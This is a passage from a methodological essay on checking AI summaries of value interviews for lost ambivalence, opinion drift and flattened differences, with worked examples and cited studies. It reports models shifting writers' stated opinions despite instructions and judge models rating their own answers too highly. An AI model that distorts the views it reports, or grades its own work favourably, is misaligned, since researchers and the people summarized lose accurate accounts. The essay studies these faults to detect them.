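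| Summary | Both sides? | Strength? | Unsettled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believes in honest, compassionate communication; her father's death taught her balance" | No | No | No, "balance" settles it |
| "Believes in telling the truth but makes an exception for family" | Only vaguely | No | No, it supplies a rule |
| "Thinks patients deserve the truth, although she once asked a doctor to hide her dying father's prognosis from him" | Yes | No | No, "once" suggests a lapse |
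| "Thinks patients nearly always deserve the truth, but she asked a doctor to hide her dying father's prognosis from him and would do it again" | Yes | Yes | Yes, though only by implication |

The last one comes from the plainer summary that did well on precision and recall. It passes, but a hurried reader might still assume that Ana has some principle in mind. A faithful one-sentence version closes that gap:

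> Ana thinks patients nearly always deserve the truth, but she asked a doctor to hide her dying father's prognosis from him and would do it again. She gives no rule that reconciles the two.

The summary still needs to include her prayer and her uncertainty about AI, which are separate vital items. It should present prayer as how she gets through a case that her rules don't cover. "She resolves the conflict through prayer" would again make the conflict sound more settled than it is.

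Whether the conflict is still open is the hardest question to judge, because someone who has read the transcript tends to read Ana's doubts into the summary. It's better to give the summary alone to another person or a judge model and ask, "Has Ana decided which matters more?", with "yes", "no" and "the summary doesn't say" as the possible answers. If the answer is "yes", the summary fails, and the reader should also quote the words that gave that impression so that the summarizer can remove them. Those words are likely to include "balance", "ultimately" and "learned".

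The check must also catch summaries that invent ambivalence. Otherwise, a summarizer could pass every time by adding "but she sees both sides" to each summary, and the neutral essays suggest that models may tend to do this. Counter-questions help reduce positivity bias, but they can also prompt invented doubts. The checker should therefore include interviews whose item lists contain no conflict, and count how often the summary adds one. Reporting the rates of both missed and invented conflicts shows whether a summarizer is preserving ambivalence or just hedging.

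A sharper test is to make a small edit to the transcript and summarize it again. Replacing Ana's "I would do the same again" with "I was wrong to ask" turns her ambivalence into a change of mind, so a faithful summary should now report regret. If the model writes that her father's death taught her balance in both cases, it is adding a stock lesson rather than reporting what Ana said. Researchers could try this on real material, since Anthropic has released the 1,250 workplace interviews from its first test of the tool. They would first have to pick out the interviews with real conflicts, because many are about ordinary work.

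### "But we need a verdict"

A developer who has to decide what a chatbot tells dying patients may find a summary useless if it calls the interviewee's view "unsettled". The chatbot will either disclose a prognosis or not, and a summary without a verdict seems to leave the developer with the same decision.

A summary that preserves nurses' ambivalence hands the choice back to the developer, as it should. She can then see that the choice is hers and defend it. If the summarizer resolves the ambivalence without telling her, she will believe that she is following what nurses want.

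The damage grows when many interviews are combined. Imagine 1,000 nurses who are all as torn as Ana, and who might all prefer a chatbot that first finds out how much the patient wants to know. If a summarizer reports only the side each nurse talked about more, the merged report might list 600 nurses in favor of telling patients and 400 in favor of protecting them. A developer could reasonably conclude that there are two camps and offer hospitals a setting for each. Anthropic similarly concluded from its interviews that hope and alarm often appeared in the same person and did not divide people into optimists and pessimists.

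If a project needs a verdict from each person, the interviewer can ask, "If you had to choose, which would it be?" The answer belongs in a separate field next to the summary of the conflict, with its line number and with "no answer" as an option. A forced choice is weak evidence, and people may give one just to finish the interview, but it at least comes from them rather than from the model.

The objection is right about small hesitations. Almost anyone who talks for ten minutes will mention a drawback of something she supports, and a summary that treats each one as a deep conflict would be unreadable. Grading mostly prevents this, because the summary only has to keep conflicts between vital items. But Ana said she wasn't sure what an AI system should do in her place, so a developer who needs an answer to that question will have to get it from someone else.

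## Testing for drift toward the model's views and toward sameness

All the checks so far compare one summary with one interview. A set of summaries can do reasonably well on these checks and still misreport a thousand people as a group, because small errors that each look like a judgment call may all be biased in the same direction.

Summaries can drift, making nurses as a group seem keener on telling patients the truth than they are. They can also lose the differences between people, so that nurses who disagree sharply all seem to hold mild versions of one view. Either error can happen alone, because shifting every summary by the same amount leaves the nurses as far apart as before, and moving the extremes on both sides equally toward the middle leaves the average unchanged.

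Detecting drift toward the model's views or toward sameness requires more than one summary. "She believes in honest, compassionate communication" might be an excellent summary of the nurse who works next to Ana, and becomes suspicious only when the model writes it about fifty nurses. If a summary makes someone sound slightly more favorable to disclosure than her transcript does, two careful readers could disagree about whether it is wrong.

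### Models that shifted opinions they were told to keep

The clearest evidence of drift comes from social media posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine models short Twitter posts for or against abortion, atheism, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They asked the models to improve the posts, polish them or make them more engaging, while keeping "the user's voice and meaning". A set of five text classifiers scored every post before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

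The models shifted opinions on most topics, and models from different companies usually shifted them in the same direction. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. It often reversed the writer's position. It turned 60.8% of the posts against feminism into posts in favor of it, but only 0.4% of the posts in favor into posts against it. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model of the nine, did much better but erred in the same direction (18.8% and 0.9%). The main analysis excludes these reversals, on the grounds that few people would publish a post that contradicts their views, and it still finds the shift.

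Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked models for their own statement on each topic. The more favorable the statement, the more the model tended to shift posts in favor, but the correlation was moderate (0.41) and accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the shifts. Atheism was an exception. The models spoke well of it when asked directly, but their edits tended to move posts against it. Many of the posts labeled "against atheism" were just Christian, such as a line from the Ten Commandments, and the edited versions sounded more devout. Ana's summary left out her prayer, although this result would suggest that a model would emphasize it. A model's stated views are therefore a poor predictor of how it will summarize other people.

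The shifts may not all come from the models' opinions. Gemma shifted posts toward favoring both Clinton and Trump, which looks more like a tendency to sound positive than a political view. But in a related test, it turned 21.8% of arguments for the death penalty into posts against it and almost never did the reverse, which positivity can't explain. Some reversals happen because a model misses sarcasm. One writer mocked the alarm over melting ice and tagged the post as being about a hoax, and a Ministral model turned it into a sincere call for climate action. A model could misread sarcasm in a typed interview the same way.

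The classifiers also labeled only 81.6% of the human posts on feminism correctly, and they might score polished writing as more favorable than it is. To check the scores, the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views. The measured shifts moved in the expected directions, so the scores do pick up something real. Improving a two-sentence post differs from summarizing an interview in the third person, so the sizes of these shifts probably don't carry over to summaries. But an instruction to preserve meaning may not be enough there either.

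### Separating the shift from the loss of spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the effect of an AI editor with a simple equation:

$$f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$$

Here $x$ is the person's original opinion and $f(x)$ is the opinion the edited text expresses. The model's neutral point, $\nu$ (nu), is the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The number $m$, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion remains, so $1-m$ is how strongly the model pulls opinions toward $\nu$.

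Suppose five nurses rate how far they favor telling patients everything, and a summarizer has $m = 0.6$ and $\nu = 0.7$:

| Nurse | Her view | View in the summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | +0.16 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |

The average rises by 0.08, which is $(1-m)$ times the distance from the true average to $\nu$. The gap between any two nurses shrinks to 60% of its original size, so the largest gap falls from 0.80 to 0.48. A checker who sampled only the fourth nurse would find nothing wrong.

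The shift can change a conclusion even if it looks small. If everyone above 0.5 counts as a supporter, two of the five nurses support full disclosure before summarizing and three do afterward. Interviewing more people wouldn't correct the shift. With 1,000 nurses whose views varied as much as these do, chance would typically move the average by about 0.009, so the summarizer's shift would be about nine times as large.

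If $\nu$ were 0.5 instead, the average would not move, but the differences between the nurses would still shrink to 60% of their original size. A project that checked only averages would miss the shrinkage.

The straight line is a simplification that makes the algebra work. The curves that the researchers fitted to real edits were not straight, and they varied by topic, so a summarizer needs separate estimates for separate questions. (The researchers were mainly interested in social networks, where people react to one another's edited posts. In their simulations, that feedback made the shift in average opinion up to 8.9 times as large as the editing alone. An interview study has no such loop unless the participants read the summaries and respond.)

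To estimate both numbers, a researcher can score the transcripts and the summaries on the same scale and fit a line that predicts the summary scores from the transcript scores. Its slope is $m$, and its intercept divided by $1-m$ is $\nu$. But noise in the transcript scores flattens the line. If a quarter of the variation in those scores is noise, a perfect summarizer will seem to have an $m$ of about 0.75 and to pull everyone toward the group's average. If two people score each transcript independently, the researcher can estimate the noise and allow for it.

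AI summaries of news vary less in political slant and anger than the articles they summarize. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 41,331 summaries of news articles from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The browsers neutralized 34.9% of articles friendly to the Democrats and 33.3% of hostile ones. For the Republicans, they neutralized 41.2% of friendly articles but only 22.6% of hostile ones. Hostile articles were about five times as common, so in total the browsers softened more criticism than praise. The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to only 2.3% of the others.

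Xia and colleagues mostly welcome this, and they may be right for news. In a value interview, though, a summary that makes an angry person sound calm misreports her. They also caution that the uneven treatment of the two parties may come from the articles, since writers might praise and attack Republicans in different ways. Testing on ordinary texts can't settle this, because the texts on the two sides differ in more than stance.

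### What three models found in 154 life stories

Life stories are much closer to value interviews. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) used interview passages, averaging about 3,500 words, in which 154 Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Three models had to summarize each passage in five to seven sentences, focusing on how the person finds meaning in life, and then list the person's "Core Values". The models were small and open (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B) because the researchers could not send such private material to a company's servers.

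The models listed resilience, family and personal growth most often. This alone doesn't prove drift, because people who tell their life story to a psychologist often do describe overcoming something, and a question about meaning encourages uplifting answers. The researchers had no human list of values for comparison. They point out that language models also tend to end invented stories on a note of growth, which makes it plausible that the emphasis on growth comes from the models.

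Differences between groups are similarly hard to interpret. The models listed faith more often for Black interviewees than for white interviewees. But 71% of the Black participants called themselves very spiritual, compared with 26% of the white participants, so that difference was probably accurate.

To separate the models' habits from real differences, Subbiah and colleagues reran the same transcripts with one added sentence that gave the interviewee's race and sex. Any change in the listed values had to come from that sentence. All three models listed self-awareness or growth less often for Black men. Llama 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. It's hard to see why knowing that a man is Black should make his own words show less self-awareness, even if a reader may reasonably use such background to interpret a story.

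Three psychology students who knew the interviews well also rated summaries of eight of them. They scored faithfulness from 1 to 4 and noted any stereotypes:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, women | 3.54 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| Faithfulness, men | 2.71 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| Faithfulness, Black interviewees | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.71 |
| Faithfulness, white interviewees | 3.33 | 2.54 | 2.71 |
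| Racial stereotypes, Black interviewees | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| Racial stereotypes, white interviewees | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender stereotypes, women | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Gender stereotypes, men | 33% | 25% | 33% |

All three models did worse on interviews with men, which surprised the researchers. Racial differences in the faithfulness ratings varied in direction from model to model. With only eight interviews, one bad summary of a man's interview could account for much of a gap, and the raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44).

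The students' comments are more informative than the scores. One interviewee had described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a summary described this as a "hatred for white people". The models also repeatedly left out or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Another interviewee talked at length about being molested as a child, but her summary didn't mention it, possibly because safety training had made the model avoid the subject. If a model tends to leave out the worst things that happened to people but keep their recovery, resilience will be a prominent theme in its summaries.

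Subbiah and colleagues suspect that larger models may not fix these problems and could even be more biased. They base this on the 3-billion-parameter model producing the fewest stereotypes, which is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. They also describe many of the measured shifts as small and allow that some models may be good enough in practice. Nobody has published the same test on a current frontier model with these interviews, and the privacy rules make it unlikely that anyone will.

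### Whose views a group summary loses

Summaries can also lose differences between people when a model summarizes everyone at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced the dataset DeliberationBank to study this, which contains 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one of the questions and then rated a model's summary, including how well it represented them. The paper found that models represented self-described minorities worse than other people.

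General-purpose judge models were poor substitutes for these raters. Their scores never correlated with the human ratings above 0.4. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human ratings, because only one person made each rating. The researchers trained a small judge on the human ratings, which reached a correlation of about 0.48, and used it to compare 18 summarizers.

The models represented people who thought they held a minority view less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs and by about 0.02 for a question about how AI changes life. Groups drawn at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the models represented those less well too (by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI). Fewer than one in ten people belonged to both groups. People who thought they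 were in the minority often held fairly common views, and many expressed uncertainty, as Ana does about machines.

These results concern group summaries and don't measure how well models summarize one person. A summary of 1,000 opinions has to give less room to a view that few people hold, so part of the lower score for minorities would appear even in a fair summary. That reason doesn't justify leaving Ana's prayer out of a summary of her alone. The results also depend on the researchers' own judge, whose agreement with people is still modest.

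### Reversing the stance and summarizing again

Drift is easiest to see when two transcripts differ only in which side the person takes. A researcher can create such pairs by rewriting real transcripts so that the person holds the opposite view just as firmly, with the same doubts and at the same length. Here is part of Ana's interview and its mirror:

| Line | Original | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Patients deserve the truth." | "Patients deserve to be spared bad news." |
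| 2 | "Well, nearly always." | "Well, nearly always." |
| 3 | "When my father was dying, I asked his doctor to hide the prognosis from him." | "When my father was dying, I asked his doctor to tell him the prognosis." |
| 4 | "I would do the same again." | "I would do the same again." |
| 5 | "Some of my colleagues tell patients everything. I don't think they're wrong." | "Some of my colleagues tell patients nothing. I don't think they're wrong." |

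If the original scores $x$ on disclosure, the mirror should score $1-x$, and the two summaries should average 0.5. With the summarizer from the earlier example, the summaries of a pair at 0.1 and 0.9 score 0.34 and 0.82. Their average is 0.58, so the summarizer shifts views by 0.08 toward disclosure. They are 0.48 apart when they should be 0.80 apart, so the summaries keep 60% of the original difference. One set of pairs measures both effects, whatever the real interviewees believe.

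*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the same idea on the care records of 617 older people in London. A model rewrote each record with the person's gender swapped, and four models then summarized both versions. Google's Gemma wrote more about physical and mental health when the person was a man, and it played down women's needs more often than men's. Meta's Llama 3, released the same year as Gemma, showed no significant differences. A clean result for one model is not evidence that another is unbiased, so a project has to repeat the test when it changes models.

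Two of Rickman's precautions are worth copying. Before scoring any summaries, he ran his three scoring tools on the paired originals and dropped one because it gave different scores to records that differed only in gender. For mirrored interviews, the equivalent check is that the scores for a transcript and its mirror add up to 1. He also excluded records that would no longer make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Reversing a stance changes far more words than reversing a gender, so a person should read every mirrored transcript and discard any that don't sound like something a real person would say.

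The same design works for a single item. To test whether a model drops religious reasons, a researcher can replace "I pray, and that decides it" with "I sleep on it, and that decides it" and check whether the summary of each version keeps the reason. Suppose that, in 100 such pairs, the summaries keep both reasons 60 times, neither 14 times, only the secular reason 20 times and only the prayer 6 times. The 74 pairs in which both reasons were kept or both were dropped show no preference. If the model treated the two reasons alike, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 among the other 26 would occur only about 1% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence of drift, without anyone having to decide what the model's own view of prayer is.

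### Matching summaries back to interviews

A more direct test for sameness is to give a person or a judge model one summary and ten transcripts and ask which transcript the summary came from. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

A matcher can pick the right transcript using details that have nothing to do with values. If Ana is the only nurse who lost her father, a summary that mentions him identifies her even if it gets her values completely wrong. The researcher should therefore remove names, jobs and events from the summary, leaving only what it says about her values, and choose transcripts from people in similar situations. Ana's flawed summary would then read "puts patient autonomy first and believes in honest, compassionate communication", which could describe most nurses. A summary that said she "decides by prayer when the rules run out" would narrow the candidates a good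 deal.

The matcher also has to see one summary at a time. In the example with five nurses, the summaries keep the nurses in the right order, so someone who saw all five together could match every one by lining them up. Someone who saw each summary alone and picked the transcript with the closest view would get only three right, because the first nurse's summary (0.34) is closest to the second nurse's transcript and the second nurse's summary (0.46) is closest to the third's.

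A low score could mean that the summarizer lost differences between people or that the people really have similar values. To find out which, the researcher can run the same test with each person's item list in place of the summary. If matchers place 90% of the lists correctly but only 60% of the summaries, the summarizer has lost differences that were in the transcripts. If they do badly with both, the transcripts may have contained few differences.

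Matching can also show which sentences are too general. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) worked with reviews and counted a sentence as generic if statements from other summaries strongly implied it. For interviews, checking each claim against other people's transcripts is more informative. A claim that 95 of 100 transcripts support may be true of Ana, but a reader learns almost nothing about her from it. If a set of summaries contains many such claims while the item lists are full of distinctive reasons, the summarizer probably tends to select claims that are safe to make about anyone.

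Matching is a poor test for drift. If a model made every nurse sound more favorable to disclosure by the same amount, matchers might still do well, because they could recognize each nurse by her particular reasons.

### Counting themes across models

The third test counts how often each theme appears when several models summarize the same interviews, and compares the counts with the item lists. Here is an invented example with 200 nurses:

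| Theme | Item lists | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 20% | 55% | 52% |
| Autonomy | 30% | 48% | 31% |
| Prayer or faith | 20% | 11% | 19% |

Model A adds autonomy to its summaries and drops faith, while Model B does neither, so those errors are tendencies of Model A. Both models add resilience, and comparing their summaries with each other would not reveal that error because both contain it.

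Models are likely to agree in this way. In the life stories, the same positive themes topped the lists. In van Nuenen's study, three models rewrote personal narratives, and each of the 13 style features he measured moved in the same direction for all three. Four models in the expert study also shared an excess of "security" codes.

Models also tend to agree about what matters in a text. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models pick the most important fifth of the sentences in each of 120 web documents, then compared these picks with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document, that meant 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers shared about 4 of their 14, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, shared nearly 9. Some of that overlap came from the sentences' positions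 in the document. With that removed, a typical pair of models still agreed more than twice as much as two readers did, and pairs from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. Part of the gap between models and readers may arise because the models all followed the same instruction and the readers followed none. Even so, adding more models to the comparison can't replace item lists that a person has written or at least checked.

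The counts should also record which interviews gained or lost a theme, because totals can hide errors that offset each other. An older study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), found that GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the framing of 24.8% of the news interviews it summarized. Across the models in that study, 7.3% to 8.6% of summaries went from neutral to negative and 8.9% to 13.1% went from negative to neutral. A tally of negative summaries would have barely changed. Offsetting errors like these aren't drift, but they still misrepresent many interviews, which is bad for the people concerned.

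### Finding the cause

Drift can come from the prompt as well as the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the published prompt for the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which uses the model Grok to add background to people's posts. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported the writer's side about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The difference was no longer statistically significant without the guideline that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Adding background is not summarizing, but the same test works for any prompt. In a value study, the first line to try removing might be one that asks how the person "finds meaning" or "has grown".

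Once a researcher has estimated $m$ and $\nu$, it's tempting to keep the summaries and correct the numbers, by solving the equation for $x$:

$$x = \frac{f(x) - (1-m)\nu}{m}$$

For the five nurses, this correction turns the average of 0.58 back into 0.50. It is a reasonable way to see how much drift affected a published average, provided the estimates come from the same topic and prompt. It's much less reliable for individuals, because dividing by 0.6 makes any error in a person's score about 1.7 times as large. It also corrects only scores, so if the summary replaced the first nurse's reasons with compassion, a developer who sees her corrected score of 0.10 still won't know why she wants to spare patients the truth.

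## Comparing with a second, independent summarizer

A researcher who knows that a summarizer tends to add autonomy and drop prayer still has to find which of a thousand summaries contain those errors. Writing and auditing an item list for every interview would identify them, but it takes a lot of work. An easier way to find sentences worth checking is to have another model summarize the same interview without seeing the first summary, then look at where the two differ.

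### The blind second summary

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give a second model the transcript, the research question and the same length limit, in a fresh session that doesn't include the first summary.
2. Split both summaries into claims.
3. Pair up claims that report the same thing at the same strength. "Puts autonomy first" doesn't pair with "agreed, without much conviction, that autonomy matters".
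4. Look up every unpaired claim in the transcript. Delete it if the transcript doesn't support it. If the transcript does support it and it is vital, put it in the final summary.

Suppose the second model writes this about Ana:

> Ana believes in being honest with patients. When the rules run out, she decides by prayer. Her father's death taught her balance.

Here is how it lines up with the flawed summary:

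| First summary | Second summary | Transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts patient autonomy first | | Line 6: only "I suppose", when asked | Invention caught |
| Believes in compassionate communication | | No support | Invention caught |
| | Decides by prayer when the rules run out | Line 7 | Omission caught |
| Believes in honest communication | Believes in being honest with patients | Nobody looks, but line 1 supports it | Correct |
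| Father's death taught her balance | Father's death taught her balance | Nobody looks, and no line supports it | Invention missed |

The first summary omits the prayer, but the second includes a sentence about it that someone can check. The comparison doesn't catch "balance" because both models wrote it. It also misses four vital items that both summaries leave out: "nearly always", Ana's request to the doctor, her readiness to make it again, and her uncertainty about AI. The corrected summary would make three claims, two of them supported, which would raise precision from 0.25 to 0.67 but recall only from 0.125 to 0.25.

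Both summaries still need to be checked against the transcript. For Ana, keeping only what appears in both would delete the prayer and keep "balance", while keeping everything that appears in either would restore "puts patient autonomy first".

### How this differs from asking a judge

A judge model checks the first summary for faults. If asked whether line 3 supports "taught her balance", it may well answer no, so a judge can catch an error that two summarizers share. It is much weaker on omissions, as *One note in three* (2026) also reports from the clinical benchmark. A blind summarizer writes down what seems important without having to detect omissions, which show up when someone aligns the two summaries.

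Judges also have trouble with statements that interpret what a person meant, which are common in value summaries. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this on interviews with eight school mathematics teachers about critical thinking and AI. They divided the interviews into 712 excerpts, and five models wrote a one-sentence interpretation of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored all 3,560 sentences. People scored 60 of them, 12 from each model, for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters per sentence.

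The judge's ranking of the five models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, but with only five models, a correlation that high could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The human raters put GPT-5.1 first, and the judge put it third. Both put the same two models at the bottom, and Han and colleagues conclude that a judge can at least screen out weak models. The evidence for this is weak, since two random rankings of five models would share their bottom two one time in ten. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also frequently stopped mid-sentence, which is an easy fault to spot.

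The sentences on which the judge and the raters disagreed most are more informative. One excerpt began "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model interpreted it as describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this interpretation 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, while the raters' average was 2.22. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that she was astonished. The raters gave that sentence 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 because the speaker had not explicitly said so.

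These are extreme cases, so they don't show how often the judge is wrong. But a judge with the same tendencies could reject "she agreed without much conviction" as a reading of Ana's "I suppose", because Ana never says how convinced she is. The scores from judges of group summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings, which is another reason for caution.

### Judges that prefer their own work

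If the judge is the model that wrote the summary, it will probably rate the summary too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models. Models favored their own answers slightly less when the names were shown, so the preference probably comes from a style or a standard for good answers that the writer and judge share.

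Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some models' high ratings of their own work may have been accurate. This hardly matters for a value summary, because a model that treats prayer as a minor detail will omit it and still give the summary a good rating.

A judge from the same model family as the summarizer can still favor the summarizer's text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of open models and never let a model judge its own text. Judges still supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Much of this preference was associated with how predictable the judge found the wording.

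Closed questions don't eliminate self-preference bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), 12 language models judged whether answers followed instructions that software can verify, such as "no commas". Eleven wrongly passed their own failed answers more often than those of unrelated models, although the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code when it had written the code itself. A vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The omission check also relies on closed questions, so the model that wrote a summary shouldn't answer them.

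### How often two summarizers make the same mistake

A second summary helps only when its errors differ from the first one's. Let $p$ be the probability that a summarizer drops a given vital item, and suppose it is the same for both summarizers. Let $\rho$ (rho) be the correlation between their omissions. Then

$$P(\text{both drop the item}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is how often both would drop the item by coincidence. The second is the covariance, which for two yes/no events with the same $p$ equals $\rho$ times the variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing the whole expression by $p$ gives the share of the first summarizer's omissions that the second one repeats. The rest, $(1-p)(1-\rho)$, is the share that the comparison can reveal. With $p = 0.2$:

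| Correlation $\rho$ | Both drop the item | First summary's omissions revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If 1,000 interviews contain six vital items each, as Ana's does, each summarizer drops about 1,200 of the 6,000 items. The two summarizers drop the same 240 items if their omissions are independent, and the same 720 if $\rho$ is 0.5.

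Measurements from other tasks suggest that 0.5 is a realistic error correlation for two strong models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The formula gives nearly the same figure, about 7.4 for two models that are each wrong 8% of the time.

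Studies of other tasks have found correlations above and below this value. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software and found a correlation of about 0.52. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Omissions from interview summaries might correlate differently, because summarizers choose what to include rather than answer a question with one right answer.

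Using a second summarizer from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to deciding whether a transcript line supports a claim. The average correlation was 0.44 between models in the same family and 0.39 between models in different families, and the three most similar pairs each contained models from two different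 companies.

Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, where models' errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the larger Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to the other Qwen model's. Using a summarizer from a different family is worth trying, but a project has to measure how much it helps.

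The transcript itself is another source of shared errors in value interviews. Both summarizers read the interviewer's paraphrases as well as the person's answers, so two unrelated models could both describe the participant in the abortion interview as "torn", a word used by the interviewer, GPT-4. Cutting the interviewer's turns down to bare questions in the second model's copy might prevent some of these errors.

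### Choosing the second summarizer

The easiest option is to run the same model again, but a second run reveals few of the first run's omissions. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which facts 13 older models kept when they summarized research papers and meeting transcripts. Repeated runs of one model agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. If $\rho$ is the same for interview summaries, and the model drops 20% of vital items, a second run would reveal only 16 to 20% of the first run's omissions. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families. All 13 models matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly.

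Rewording the prompt probably adds little by itself. When Kohli reworded it, the correlation between the nine models barely changed (0.394 against 0.391), and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. Changing the prompt is more useful for testing a suspicion about one of its lines, such as a request to say how the person "finds meaning".

Comparing summaries with those from another company's model can reveal habits specific to one model, such as adding autonomy to people's values. The extra computing is cheap, but the project has to send its interviews to a second company, which participants may not have agreed to. A small open model that runs on the project's own computers, as in the study of life stories, avoids this problem. Its errors may also be more independent of the first model's. In the Hossain study, the correlation between the errors of frontier models and small open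 models was only 0.07.

The small models were right only 66% of the time. Based on those averages, a small model would expose about 55% of a frontier model's errors, compared with 40% for a second frontier model. But the small model would disagree with the frontier model being checked in about 35% of cases, compared with about 6% for a second frontier model. A reviewer would have to check more than five times as many disagreements, most of them caused by the small model's mistakes.

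A human second summarizer takes the most time, perhaps half an hour for each ten-minute interview, but is the most likely to expose habits that models share. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's. The Wikipedia summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while most of the models concentrated on the endings, especially when they had the full text. Comparing two of those models could easily have missed this. A model that summarized interviews the same way might give too much weight to whatever the interviewee said last.

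The human summary is not necessarily right, though. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu and Tian (2026) had five AI systems and three trained people label 2,560 messages from teachers. The people agreed with one another much more than with the systems (0.52 against 0.30 on a measure of overlap). But an expert who didn't know which labels came from people preferred the human ones only 51.5% of the time. For several labels, the expert sided with the systems against a bias that the human coders shared. Settling a mismatch between a human summary and a model's therefore also requires checking the transcript.

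| Second summarizer | Cost | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | One more model call | Items and inventions that come and go between runs | The model's stable habits |
| Same model, different prompt | A model call and a new prompt | Effects of the prompt's wording | The model's stable habits |
| Model from another family | A model call, plus sharing the data or running a model locally | Habits of one model | Habits that models share |
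| Person | About half an hour per interview | Habits that models share | Habits that people share |

A sensible approach is to have a strong model from another company write a second summary of every interview, if the consent terms allow it, and to have a person do the same for a small random sample.

### What agreement is worth

Disagreement between two summaries is a reason to check the transcript, though agreement is only weak evidence that either one is faithful. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives some direct support for using disagreement this way. It flagged likely errors without knowing the right answers, by measuring how improbable the first model's answer was according to a second model.

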